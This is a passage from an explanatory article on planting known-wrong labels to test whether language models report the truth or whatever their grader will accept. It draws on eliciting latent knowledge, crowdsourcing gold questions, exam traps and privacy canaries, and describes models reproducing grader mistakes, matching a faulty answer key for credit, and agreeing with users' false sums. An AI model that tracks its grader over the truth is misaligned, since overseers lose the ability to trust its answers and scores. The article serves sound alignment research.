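# Planting known-wrong labels to test whether a model tracks the truth or its grader

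## What does it mean for a model to track its grader instead of the truth?

Planting known-wrong labels tests whether a machine-learning model gives the answers that are true or the answers its grader will accept. A grader is whatever supplies the labels, marks or reward, such as a person, a second model acting as judge, an answer key or a set of software tests. Developers train and score language models largely through graders, but a model that follows the truth and a model that follows the grader behave alike wherever the grader is right. To tell them apart, someone who knows the right answer deliberately has the grader accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, then checks whether the model follows the truth or the grader.

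A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a lot of text, show it questions paired with labels, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each label more probable. The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer without a label to copy, the grader returns a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more frequent.

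In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. In some runs the grader was an answer key, which compared the answer with reference strings, and in others it was a judge model, which read the question and answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 different (held-out) questions for testing, which show whether a model has learned something general or only memorised the training set.

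Both procedures get information about the truth only through the grader. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical account of human labelling, treats each label as a noisy reading of a hidden true value. The noise includes random errors, such as lapses of attention, and systematic ones, such as a labeller's consistent bias in one direction.

### Ten questions and one bad entry

A quiz asks for the capitals of ten countries. The answer key is right on nine, but it lists Australia's capital as Sydney instead of Canberra. Two models take the quiz, and both know all ten capitals. The truth-tracking model gives the answer it has best reason to think true, whatever the grader would accept. The grader-tracking model gives the answer it expects the grader to accept, even when that answer is false.

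| | Answer key | Truth-tracking model | Grader-tracking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other capitals | right | right | right |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |
| Score by the key | – | 9 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Score by the truth | 9 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

Only the Australian question distinguishes the models. They are indistinguishable on the other nine, and adding a thousand more correctly marked questions would not help. Scoring against the answer key is misleading here because it ranks the less truthful model higher. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports the same effect at scale. When the training data and the data used to check progress contained the same labelling errors, models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

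The example makes two assumptions. The first is that both models know the capital of Australia. A real model that answers "Sydney" may simply be mistaken, which is one reason a test needs many such items and a comparison group. The second is that the grader-tracking model can anticipate the answer key. It may have trained on this very question, have access to the key, or have learned one of the grader's habits, such as always naming the largest city. Such a habit produces patterned errors, which follow something visible in the question or the answer, so a model can predict them on new items. Patternless errors fall at random, so a model can memorise them but cannot predict them on questions it has not seen.

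### The vault and its camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of the problem. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but need not show in its output. The report's example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human.

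Some of those videos seem to show the diamond in place when it has been stolen. A thief might leave a fake, or put a screen in front of the lens. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somehow. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can only train it on scenarios that people understand fully, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly in scenarios that people cannot follow.

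Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The "human simulator" uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, compares their answers. Both reporters answer that the diamond is still there when it is safe, but when a thief has fooled the camera, the simulator still answers yes while the translator answers no.

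The developers chose training scenarios in which people always know what happened, so what is there always matches what a person would believe is there. The reporter that describes the first and the reporter that describes the second therefore give identical answers and have identical loss, and nothing in the data would lead training to one rather than the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this problem and proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Its running example is a model that answers questions about weather reports. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly or single out the model that reports its real belief about it. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty,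 but honest models might still be the usual result.

There are also more than two candidates. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that "human simulator" is a misleading name, since a reporter might reason well enough to answer every training question without imitating anyone, and still fall short of what the predictor knows. This limits any test that works by making candidates disagree. Christiano and colleagues met this limit when they considered having one person operate the vault to fool another, and taking the labels from the operator, who knows what really happened. A reporter that simulates the fooled observer gets those cases wrong, but one that simulates a more careful human, who checks for all hundred software flaws the operator might have exploited, gets them right. The simulator of the careful human would still fail on a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

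### Which is easier to learn?

If tracking the truth and tracking the grader fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. People have argued for both outcomes.

On the optimistic view, honest answering is the natural thing for a model to learn, because the model already represents the facts for its main task and only has to put them into words. Christiano, who lays out both views in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports that a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expect something like this. One argument for this view is that the translator is simpler than the simulator. The translator has to specify only how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to specify an entire human model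 of the world and a way of reasoning with it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. If the truth is simpler than the grader's mistakes, a model with a good grasp of the subject might learn the truth instead of the mistakes. They cite experiments in which strong models corrected some errors of the weaker models that taught them.

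On the pessimistic view, predicting the grader is just as natural for a model as reporting the truth, and perhaps simpler, because a model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery. Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Both kinds of model share a description of the world that takes a trillion bits. A model that predicts the labeller needs perhaps 1,000 more bits to point at the part of the world that produces training labels. An honest model might need 10,000 more to specify how human language maps onto its internal concepts. The argument that honesty saves computation also weakens as models grow. Simulating the human's picture of the world takes a fixed amount of computation because that picture stays the same size, but translation becomes more involved with every layer (molecules,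 atoms, fields) between the model's concepts and a question about how many people are in the room.

Neither argument settles the matter. Nobody has measured those bit counts, and a language model trained on human writing starts out with a good deal of knowledge about both what is true and what people say is true.

### What a mistake in the data does

The two reporters have the same loss only if the grader never errs, as assumed so far. When the grader makes a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and the translator does not, so the simulator fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training would favor the simulator if the human ever makes a mistake.

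*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) had made much the same point with an example about strawberries. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. One day the second person slips and hits the button while the object is a scarf. A theory of what makes the button go down can explain that label, while a theory of strawberries can't. It also explains the ordinary cases, since strawberries make people press the button. The model that predicts the labels most accurately is therefore always a model of the labelling process.

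The bit-counting can show how much this matters. Suppose, against Christiano's example, that honest answering starts with an advantage of 9,000 bits. Suppose too that an honest model gives each wrong label a probability of about one in a thousand, while the simulator is nearly certain of it. Each mistake then costs the honest model about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). In general, with *n* labels, an error rate of *e* and a cost of *k* bits per mistake, an advantage of *B* bits is gone once

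*n* × *e* × *k* > *B*.

Here that takes 900 mistakes, or 90,000 labels at an error rate of 1%. Because the advantage is fixed while the mistakes accumulate, Christiano holds that training with endless data and uncorrected errors ends in imitation, no matter how good the inductive bias was.

The calculation holds only if the simulator can predict the mistakes. It can predict errors that follow a pattern, but it has to store each patternless error separately, which takes extra bits and removes most of the gain. The appendix on data errors in *Eliciting latent knowledge* accordingly refers to systematic error. Work on reinforcement learning also supports limiting the claim to systematic errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studied training in which a model's own most common answer replaces the label, and argues that a wrong label matters only when the errors across a batch of questions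 push the model's parameters in a shared direction. In its measurements the errors mostly cancelled out, although they built up slightly faster than chance would produce over the nine training steps measured. The claim that any mistake favours the simulator is therefore right about loss on the training set, but too strong as a prediction of what a model will do on new questions.

Christiano and colleagues did not regard data errors as the main obstacle, because training might produce the simulator even from perfect data, and a procedure with a real bias towards honesty would tolerate at least a few errors. They also thought developers could manage the errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, or train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong, which would exclude doubtful cases. They could also use fewer labels.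 A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, while one that needs a billion would require a rate of about one in a billion. If a handful of labels determines what training produces, developers should be able to find those labels by their outsized influence and check them again. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about very capable systems, for which he expected the best classifier of the labels always to involve modelling the person pressing the button.

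### Where a wrong label can be planted

Yudkowsky also proposed experimenting with a toy model of the set-up whose labeller would "sometimes make mistakes in a regular way". A planted wrong label, or plant, serves as such a mistake. The tester knows the label is wrong because they put it there, so they don't have to wait for a person to make a mistake. Testers can put plants in three places to test different things.

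An error planted in the training labels or rewards tests whether learning from it changes what the model does on questions the grader never marked. Yue and Vance copied a judge model's verdicts, except on twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, which they marked wrong by hand. They then asked the trained models for the capitals of other former states.

Planting a wrong entry in **the answer key or software tests used for evaluation** shows whether a model that can see, guess or remember how it will be scored will abandon a right answer to earn credit. The model learns nothing during such a test. If it has no way to find out or infer what the key contains, it can match the wrong entry only by luck or by making the same mistake.

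A wrong label planted in the prompt tests whether the model adopts it over the answer it would have given unaided. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) did this with labels for subjective material such as emotions. Its prompts contained up to 75 worked examples and a label for the item being tested, sometimes correct and sometimes random, and it measured how often models copied that label. Harris and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Before further training, the model was right only 52.6% of the time, and its errors came from agreeing with false sums. A model of that size should be able to do one-digit addition, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

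## Where does the idea of planting known answers come from?

A planted wrong label is useful because the tester knows the true answer in advance. People who buy data labels, run surveys, set examinations and audit models for privacy all used that advantage before anyone applied it to a model that might be following its grader. Most of them plant questions they know the right answers to and look for mistakes, but a few plant something wrong and look for copies of it, which is closer to planting a wrong label.

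### Gold questions in paid labelling

On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a company or researcher (the requester) splits a job into thousands of small paid tasks, such as tagging photographs, and offers them to anyone who has signed up. The requester doesn't know how skilled these workers are or how hard they are trying, and paying an expert to check every answer would defeat the purpose of crowdsourcing. So the requester gets reliable answers for a small number of items, called gold questions, and mixes these items in with the ordinary ones, where workers normally can't tell them apart. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers consider gold questions one of the most objective ways to measure a worker's performance.

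A worker fails a gold question by disagreeing with its answer key. The share of gold questions a worker gets right estimates their accuracy on everything else, so the requester can discard the work of people who score badly or refuse to give them more. One rule of thumb, for tasks such as estimating prices, is that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, so 400 labels would need 20.

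The accuracy of the estimate depends on which gold questions are chosen. According to Daniel and colleagues, the biggest threat is a task where nearly all the answers are the same. If 95 of every 100 photographs contain no bird, and the gold questions have the same proportions, a worker who answers "no bird" every time without looking will pass 95% of them. If half of the gold photographs contain birds, the same worker will pass only 50%. Gold questions are also expensive, since requesters tend to use crowds for jobs where nobody has the right answers yet.

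A worker may fail a gold question because they were careless, misunderstood the instructions, or gave the right answer when the key was wrong, and the failure alone does not show which.

Requesters also use gold questions to give workers feedback. With "visible gold", the worker answers, learns that the item was a test, and sees the correct answer. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tried this on Mechanical Turk in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, using 140 photographs that each contained 1 to 14 faces. Workers had to draw a box around every face. Each face's score was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero.

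Workers who got no feedback averaged 73.7 out of 100. Paying more for crowded photographs, paying bonuses afterwards, or dividing the work among several people did not improve on this, and most of these changes made the results worse. Showing workers their mistakes on one photograph in five raised the average to 75.5. An improved version reached 79.3. It tested workers often at first and less often later, showed them their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked people who kept failing.

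The gain from feedback alone is therefore small, about two points. The improved version changed several things at once, and blocking the worst workers would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that many workers left after a few tasks once they encountered visible gold questions. Feedback did seem to help workers maintain quality, which fell over time without it and held steady when the tests continued throughout the job.

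Workers learn from visible gold, so they also learn any errors in its answer key. A faulty gold question penalises a careful worker and then presents the wrong answer as correct, much as a wrong training label does to a model. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that workers can at least report a faulty answer if they can see it, which they can't with hidden gold. Both kinds also become less useful once workers learn to recognise them.

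### Attention checks in surveys

Survey researchers have the same worry about careless respondents, but most of their questions, such as how satisfied someone is at work, have no known right answer to compare with. So they plant an item whose answer doesn't depend on the respondent's opinions, usually an instructed-response item. In a list of statements to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", one line is an instruction to select "strongly disagree". Anyone clicking straight down the middle column gets it wrong. A person who clicks at random among five options still passes one time in five, so researchers often use several checks. The chance of passing three by luck is less than 1%.

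Choosing any other option counts as failing, and researchers commonly drop the people who fail, on the assumption that they were careless. But Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that most respondents who failed an instructed-response item seemed to have understood the instruction and chosen not to follow it. Some respondents regarded such checks as controlling or annoying.

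Another check uses a statement that no attentive person should accept, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Curran and Hauser (2019), in *I'm Paid Biweekly, Just Not by Leprechauns*, asked people to talk through their answers to such items. Some gave sensible reasons for answers that a researcher would have marked as careless, and this happened much more with some items than with others. As the title suggests, a person who is paid every two weeks may reject only the part about leprechauns.

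Passing an attention check shows little about how carefully a respondent read the rest of the questionnaire, since they can read one line closely and skim the next twenty.

### Traps in examinations

Examiners have the more specific suspicion that a candidate has seen the questions beforehand. A right answer can't confirm this, because a candidate who has studied would give it too. Caveon, a company that sells exam security, uses altered questions called chameleon clones. Bryant, Houck and Toton describe them in *From Design to Detection* when recounting their work with the American examining board for optometrists. During the pandemic, the board had to stretch a four-day examination over three weeks, which gave early candidates more time to pass questions on to later ones.

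To make a clone, the examiner takes an existing question, keeps its answer options, and changes a few words so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, the original question asks for the missing word in a sentence about party guests who were "enthralled" by their host's anecdotes, which were full of engaging details. In the clone, the guests are "confused" and the anecdotes are full of digressions. The clone looks like an ordinary question to an honest candidate, but one who has memorised "the party guests one is A" is likely to choose A again and be wrong.

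The examiner then scores the clones twice, with the current key and with the key to the original questions. A candidate who scores badly with the current key and well with the old one has probably seen the old questions. A single answer that matches the old key is weak evidence, because honest people also misread questions and guess. Bryant and colleagues say that 10 to 15 clones can be enough for good detection, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Clones can't show how a candidate got the material, and they miss anyone who reads carefully enough to notice the change.

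Other examiners put the trap on the internet. *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students*, an article in *The Markup*, a news site that investigates technology, describes about a dozen websites that appeared to belong to Honorlock, a company that supervises remote exams by software. In the article, a computer science student at the University of Central Florida describes tracking the sites down by their shared code and questions. Each site listed thousands of apparent exam questions with a "show answer" button that played a chime but revealed nothing. The site also recorded the visitor's mouse movements, clicks and typing. According to Honorlock's patent, a visitor's internet address can serve as evidence that a student was looking up answers on a second device.

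A student fails this test by visiting one of the sites, but a visit is weak evidence of cheating on the exam itself because the sites have no answers to copy. A mathematics teaching assistant at Princeton set a trap that could provide stronger evidence, posting a wrong solution online that cited an irrelevant theorem. The same citation in a student's work would be hard to explain as coincidence. Several students were accused based on their answers.

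Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, described the fake sites to The Markup as "entrapment". Ceceilia Parnther of St. John's University compared them to a teacher who puts the answer key on the corner of every desk and penalises students for looking. They object that the examiner creates the temptation and then punishes people for giving in to it. Without the fake sites, a student who searched for an answer might have found nothing. The objection is much weaker against chameleon clones, which offer no help to a candidate who has not already seen leaked questions.

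### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Copying between students leaves evidence even if nobody has planted answers. In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2015) studied a 242-student science course at a leading American university after a student reported cheating during the third midterm. The exam had 50 questions with four options each, and one teaching assistant supervised a nearly full room.

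Levitt and Lin compared the answers of every possible pair of students. Pairs who did not sit near each other gave the same wrong answer to 2.34 questions on average. Pairs in adjacent seats shared 1.1 more wrong answers, an increase of nearly half, though Levitt and Lin describe it as roughly a doubling. Adjacent pairs also shared 1.2 more right answers, but pairs who sat apart already shared about 31, so the increase was about 4%.

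Shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones. Suppose two students work independently, each gets 80% of the questions right, and each spreads mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. The chance that both are right on a question is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that both choose the same wrong option is 3 × (0.2 ÷ 3)², or about 1.3%. Over 50 questions they should share, on average, 32 right answers and fewer than one wrong answer. One or two extra matches would be hard to notice among the right answers but would more than double the number of shared wrong answers.

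The calculation predicts the number of shared right answers almost exactly but gives only 0.7 shared wrong answers, while Levitt and Lin observed 2.34 in unconnected pairs. Real mistakes concentrate on certain questions and options because some questions are harder and some wrong options are more tempting, so people who have never met make the same mistakes.

Friends might also make the same mistakes because they studied together. To test this, Levitt and Lin recorded where students chose to sit for the final exam before the students had to move to randomly assigned seats. If studying together explained the matches, students who had wanted to sit together should still have shared extra mistakes after being separated. They shared 0.1 more than other pairs, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students who actually sat together in the final did not share significantly more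 mistakes either. The final also had four supervisors and two versions with the questions in different orders, so we can't tell from this result which precaution stopped the copying.

Levitt and Lin then looked for individual suspects. They used each student's overall score to estimate the probability of each answer to each question, then multiplied the probabilities for the two students in a pair and summed them to get an expected number of matches. Among the 0.1% of pairs with the largest excess of shared wrong answers, neighbours appeared 62 times as often as chance would predict. Looking for shared right answers as well added only two pairs. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated. The professor reported twelve students, and four confessed before the university cancelled their hearing under pressure from parents.

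Shared mistakes can't show who copied from whom. A planted mistake avoids this problem because the tester knows where the wrong answer came from.

### Canaries in training data

Machine-learning researchers use planted data to find out what a model has memorised. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examines the risk that a model trained on private messages might later reveal a credit card number from one of them. The researchers add an artificial secret to the training data and measure how well the trained model has retained it. They call the secret a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas.

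The tester first chooses a format with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the gap at random. In one experiment this produced 281265017. The tester adds the sentence to the training data, trains the model as usual, and then calculates how probable the model finds the sentence with each of the billion numbers that could have gone in the gap. The canary's rank is its position in the list when the most probable number comes first. If *R* is the set of possible fillings and |*R*| is their number, then

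exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ (rank).

Each additional point of exposure means the canary's rank has halved. With a billion possibilities, a canary in first place has the maximum exposure of about 30, one in thousandth place has about 20, and one in the middle of the list has 1. The canary in this experiment came first. The next most probable number differed from it by one digit, and the model assigned it about one-fifteenth of the canary's probability. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, and its training data was 5 megabytes of financial news, too much for it to have memorized in full.

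Counting ranks reveals more than asking the model to complete the sentence. The canary began with 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so a simple completion would have missed a secret that the model had clearly retained. Researchers still use both tests on current language models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares probabilities as well as generated text because the secret can become slightly more probable without the model ever outputting it. Similarly, a planted wrong label might make the wrong answer more probable without making it the model's first choice.

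Testers often measure a canary's exposure by comparing it with a sample of strings kept out of the training data. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that canaries would have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44 even if the model had not memorised them, so an average of 1.4 is not evidence of memorisation. The maximum exposure also depends on how many alternatives there are, so values from different canary formats are not directly comparable.

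Results vary widely between models. Carlini and colleagues put canaries into the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which learned from more than a billion word sequences. Canaries that appeared only a few times left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 insertions raised exposure only to 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentences memorised a canary completely after four insertions. According to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), the exposure measure has since influenced audits of commercial systems and the adoption of privacy software.

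Benchmark publishers use canaries for a simpler purpose, which is to keep their tests out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tests for language models, contain a long random identifier and a request not to train on the files. Developers can search for the identifier and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the identifier anyway, it was almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document might be a web page about the benchmark rather than the test questions. A model that can't reproduce the identifier may still have been trained on the questions, because people copy them without it. Some benchmark makers have also published randomised answers.

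A canary number is neither true nor false, so it doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned. Testing for it can show what the model has memorized, but not whether the model would output a planted answer over one it had already learned.

### Mislabelled canaries in privacy audits

Privacy auditors also use canaries that conflict with what a model would otherwise conclude. They use them to test whether an outsider could work out that a particular record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured this for pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in a thousand pictures that had not been in training. Across the whole set, it identified 4% of the pictures that had been in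 training. For the most vulnerable picture, it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

The most vulnerable pictures were atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, such as pictures of people labelled "truck". Finding the worst case had taken 20,000 trained models, so Aerni and colleagues looked for a way to imitate it with less computation. They gave 500 pictures random wrong labels and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the pictures included. The attack did almost as well on these mislabelled pictures, called canaries, as on the most vulnerable natural picture.

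Mislabelling works because it separates memorisation from generalisation. Suppose the canary is a picture of a cat with the label "ship". A model that has never seen it will classify it as a cat, while a model that trained on it may have memorised "ship". With the right label, both models would predict "cat" and the auditor would learn little. Random labels also follow no pattern, so learning one canary does not help the model with the others.

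But mislabelled canaries do not always work. Aerni and colleagues examined five defences against membership inference and found that different defences needed different canaries. One defence, self-supervised learning, trains most of the model on unlabelled pictures and adds the labels only in a final step. These models gave the planted label for just 1.3% of the mislabelled pictures they had trained on, far below the 10% expected from guessing. They had still memorised unusual pictures: when the canaries came from a different image collection, an attack with access to the inside of the model identified up to 65% of them, more than twice as many as when the canaries were mislabelled.

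SELENA, another of the defences, divides the training data among several teacher models. A student model then learns about each picture only from teachers that did not train on it. The attack identified only 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled canaries. But if the training data also contains a near-duplicate of the mislabelled picture, a teacher that learned the wrong label from one copy can apply it to the other and pass it on to the student. Adding near-duplicates raised the attack's success rate to 52.7%. An auditor using only ordinary canaries would have thought both defences much safer than they were.

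In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that mislabelled pictures are not always better canaries than ordinary ones, even for more conventional training. They audited models trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the result. The limit is set by a number called epsilon, and auditors try to show how much of it the training uses. For CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8, one audit procedure detected 0.308 with mislabelled pictures and 0.285 with ordinary ones. Another detected 0.225 with mislabelled pictures and 0.405 with ordinary ones. Canaries optimised by computer for the purpose did better under both procedures, at 0.392 and 0.732, but all these figures are far below 8. A low figure may mean that the model leaks very little or that the canaries were poor.

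Canaries for language models can be strange or natural. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that unusual text is easier to identify afterwards, but text that is too unusual may be impossible to learn when training adjusts only a small part of the model. They had a language model write emails with its randomness turned up, which produced odd but readable text. They put 3,000 of these canaries into the training data and kept another 3,000 out. In one test, they gave the trained model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a canary and checked whether it could supply the next 10. They then subtracted its successes on the canaries left out of training, because a model can guess some ordinary phrases without having memorised them.

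### From disagreement to agreement

Gold questions can't catch a worker who knows the keyed answer to every question and always gives it. The table compares this worker with two others on a question with four options.

| Who is answering | Gold question (the key is right) | Planted wrong label (the key is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the truth and gives it | agrees with the key | disagrees with the key |
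| Someone who guesses at random | agrees one time in four | agrees one time in four |
| Someone who gives whatever the key accepts | agrees with the key | agrees with the key |

A gold question flags any answer that differs from a correct key, so it catches someone who guesses three times out of four but never catches someone who follows the key. When the tester plants a wrong label instead, an answer is flagged if it matches that label. This catches the key-follower every time but usually doesn't flag the guesser, who is unlikely to pick the one wrong answer that the tester chose. Chameleon clones and the marked solution at Princeton work the same way, except that a student who repeats the planted answer loses marks, while a model that repeats a planted label gains them.

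Agreement with a planted answer is good evidence only if an honest respondent would rarely give the same wrong answer. In the capitals quiz, Sydney is a poor answer to plant because it is a common mistake. Hardly anyone would answer Perth unless they had reason to think the key listed it.

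## How is the test built, and how many planted labels does it need?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will follow a faulty key in a quiz on capital cities. The tester writes one wrong answer for each of forty questions, then draws twenty of the questions at random. These are the plants, and the key accepts their wrong answers. The other twenty are the twins, comparable questions that keep their right labels and serve as controls. The model then either trains on the key or takes the quiz with some way to find out what the key contains. The tester counts how often the model gives the prepared wrong answers. The match rate is the share of plants on which it does so. The same share for the twins shows how often the model makes this kind of mistake when the key doesn't encourage it.

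### Questions the model can answer

The tester has to know the true answer to each question, and the model has to be able to give it without the key. If the model can't name the capital of Burkina Faso, copying the key is a sensible way to learn it, and a match with the planted label doesn't show that the model would abandon a correct answer.

One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge because it may be a lucky guess. Yue and Vance asked each question 32 times before training and treated a model as sure of an answer only if at least 31 replies agreed. Consistent replies can still be wrong, so the tester also has to check the answer independently. Strict screening also limits the result to answers the model is sure of. A model that keeps giving the right answer for those capitals might still follow the answer key on capitals it knows less well.

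### Which wrong answer?

Common mistakes such as Sydney make poor planted labels for models as well as for people, because models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. If two models choose at random among three wrong options, they should agree a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher agreement, reaching 97% for two closely related models, and more accurate models agreed more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

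This rules out some convenient sources of planted labels. *CHORD* (2026) describes TruthfulQA as a benchmark of questions likely to draw out common misconceptions, with a list of wrong answers for each. Those wrong answers are already written, but a model could give them without ever having seen a faulty answer key.

The honest rate is how often a model that ignores the plants would still match them. The tester can't calculate it from the number of options, because models prefer some option positions to others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejected the one-in-three baseline for this reason and used each model's own pattern of wrong answers to calculate how often two models would agree by chance. For plants, the simplest approach is to ask an untouched model the questions many times and count how often its answers match the planted labels.

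An arbitrary answer such as Perth has a very low honest rate, but it looks odd, and a model that recognises it as a plant may behave differently. A reasonable compromise is an answer of the right kind that few people would give.

Reinforcement learning sets another limit, because the grader can reward only answers the model produces. In Yue and Vance's runs, each question came up about five times, with eight answers sampled each time. An answer the model gives once in a thousand tries would have about a 4% chance of appearing at all. Yue and Vance therefore measured the effect on wrong answers that the untrained model had given in 2 to 7 of its 32 samples.

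Finally, the planted answer has to be false. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) gives examples of supposedly false statements that were true, usually because the writer denied a myth instead of asserting it. One was an answer that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. The paper recommends reading the statement aloud and asking whether a reasonable reader would think it correct.

### Drawing lots

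If the tester chooses which questions to plant, the plants may differ from the twins in some way that affects the answers, such as being about more obscure countries. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) analyses this mistake in a related setting, where someone tries to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular article. A publisher might compare the article with others that appeared after the model's training data ended. But the later articles refer to later events, so the model may treat the two groups differently even if it was trained on neither. The publisher can avoid this problem by drawing the target at random from a set of candidates beforehand and keeping the rest for comparison. With 100 candidates, a target that the model wasn't trained on has a 1% chance of ranking first.

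If plants and twins are assigned at random, any difference between the groups before the experiment is due to chance, and the tester can calculate how large a difference to expect. The two groups should also be alike in everything except the label. In a privacy audit, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used one procedure and one format to make 800 records that went into the training data and 1,000 that stayed out. It also controlled how often each planted record appeared, since repetition affects memorisation. Each plant and its twin should likewise appear equally often in the training data.

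*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) tested graders with an even closer comparison. It made seven copies of one project, put a single error into each, and had every grader mark each copy three times. Because that error was the only difference from the original, a lower average could be traced to it. The original averaged 95%, and only inventing the data lowered the mark substantially.

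Each item can also have its own control. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) trained an image classifier on a dataset with 1,000 randomly changed labels. For each of those images, it also drew a second wrong label that was not used in training. If the classifier had learned nothing from the planted labels, it should have preferred the planted label to the second one about half the time.

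Twins are an imperfect baseline in training experiments because their right labels discourage the wrong answers, so the model may give those answers less often than it would have without training. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, the wrong answers that the grader rewarded became the final answer to the training question 26% of the time for one model and 21% for the other, compared with 0.5% for the wrong answers it didn't reward. Some of that gap probably comes from penalising the unrewarded answers. A second model trained the same way but without the plants shows how often the planted answers would have appeared anyway. For plants in an evaluation key, the equivalent comparison is with the same model answering without access to the key.

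The tester should also check the procedure on cases where the result is known. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then tested models trained on increasing shares of harmful advice, which should show a growing difference. Yue and Vance ran a no-difference check by scoring their models against the list of rewarded answers from a different run, and the gap nearly disappeared (10.0% against 9.6%, and 8.3% against 7.1%). To check that the test detects a real difference, a tester could train a model to follow the faulty key and confirm that the test catches it.

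Kaplan's experiments also give a reason to test models with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. One model's answers barely changed until 90% of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

### What each kind of model should do

If a model gives the planted wrong answer to a question it trained on, it may have learned what the grader accepts, or it may have memorised that one answer and otherwise still answer truthfully. The tester has to place the errors so that the test can distinguish these two cases.

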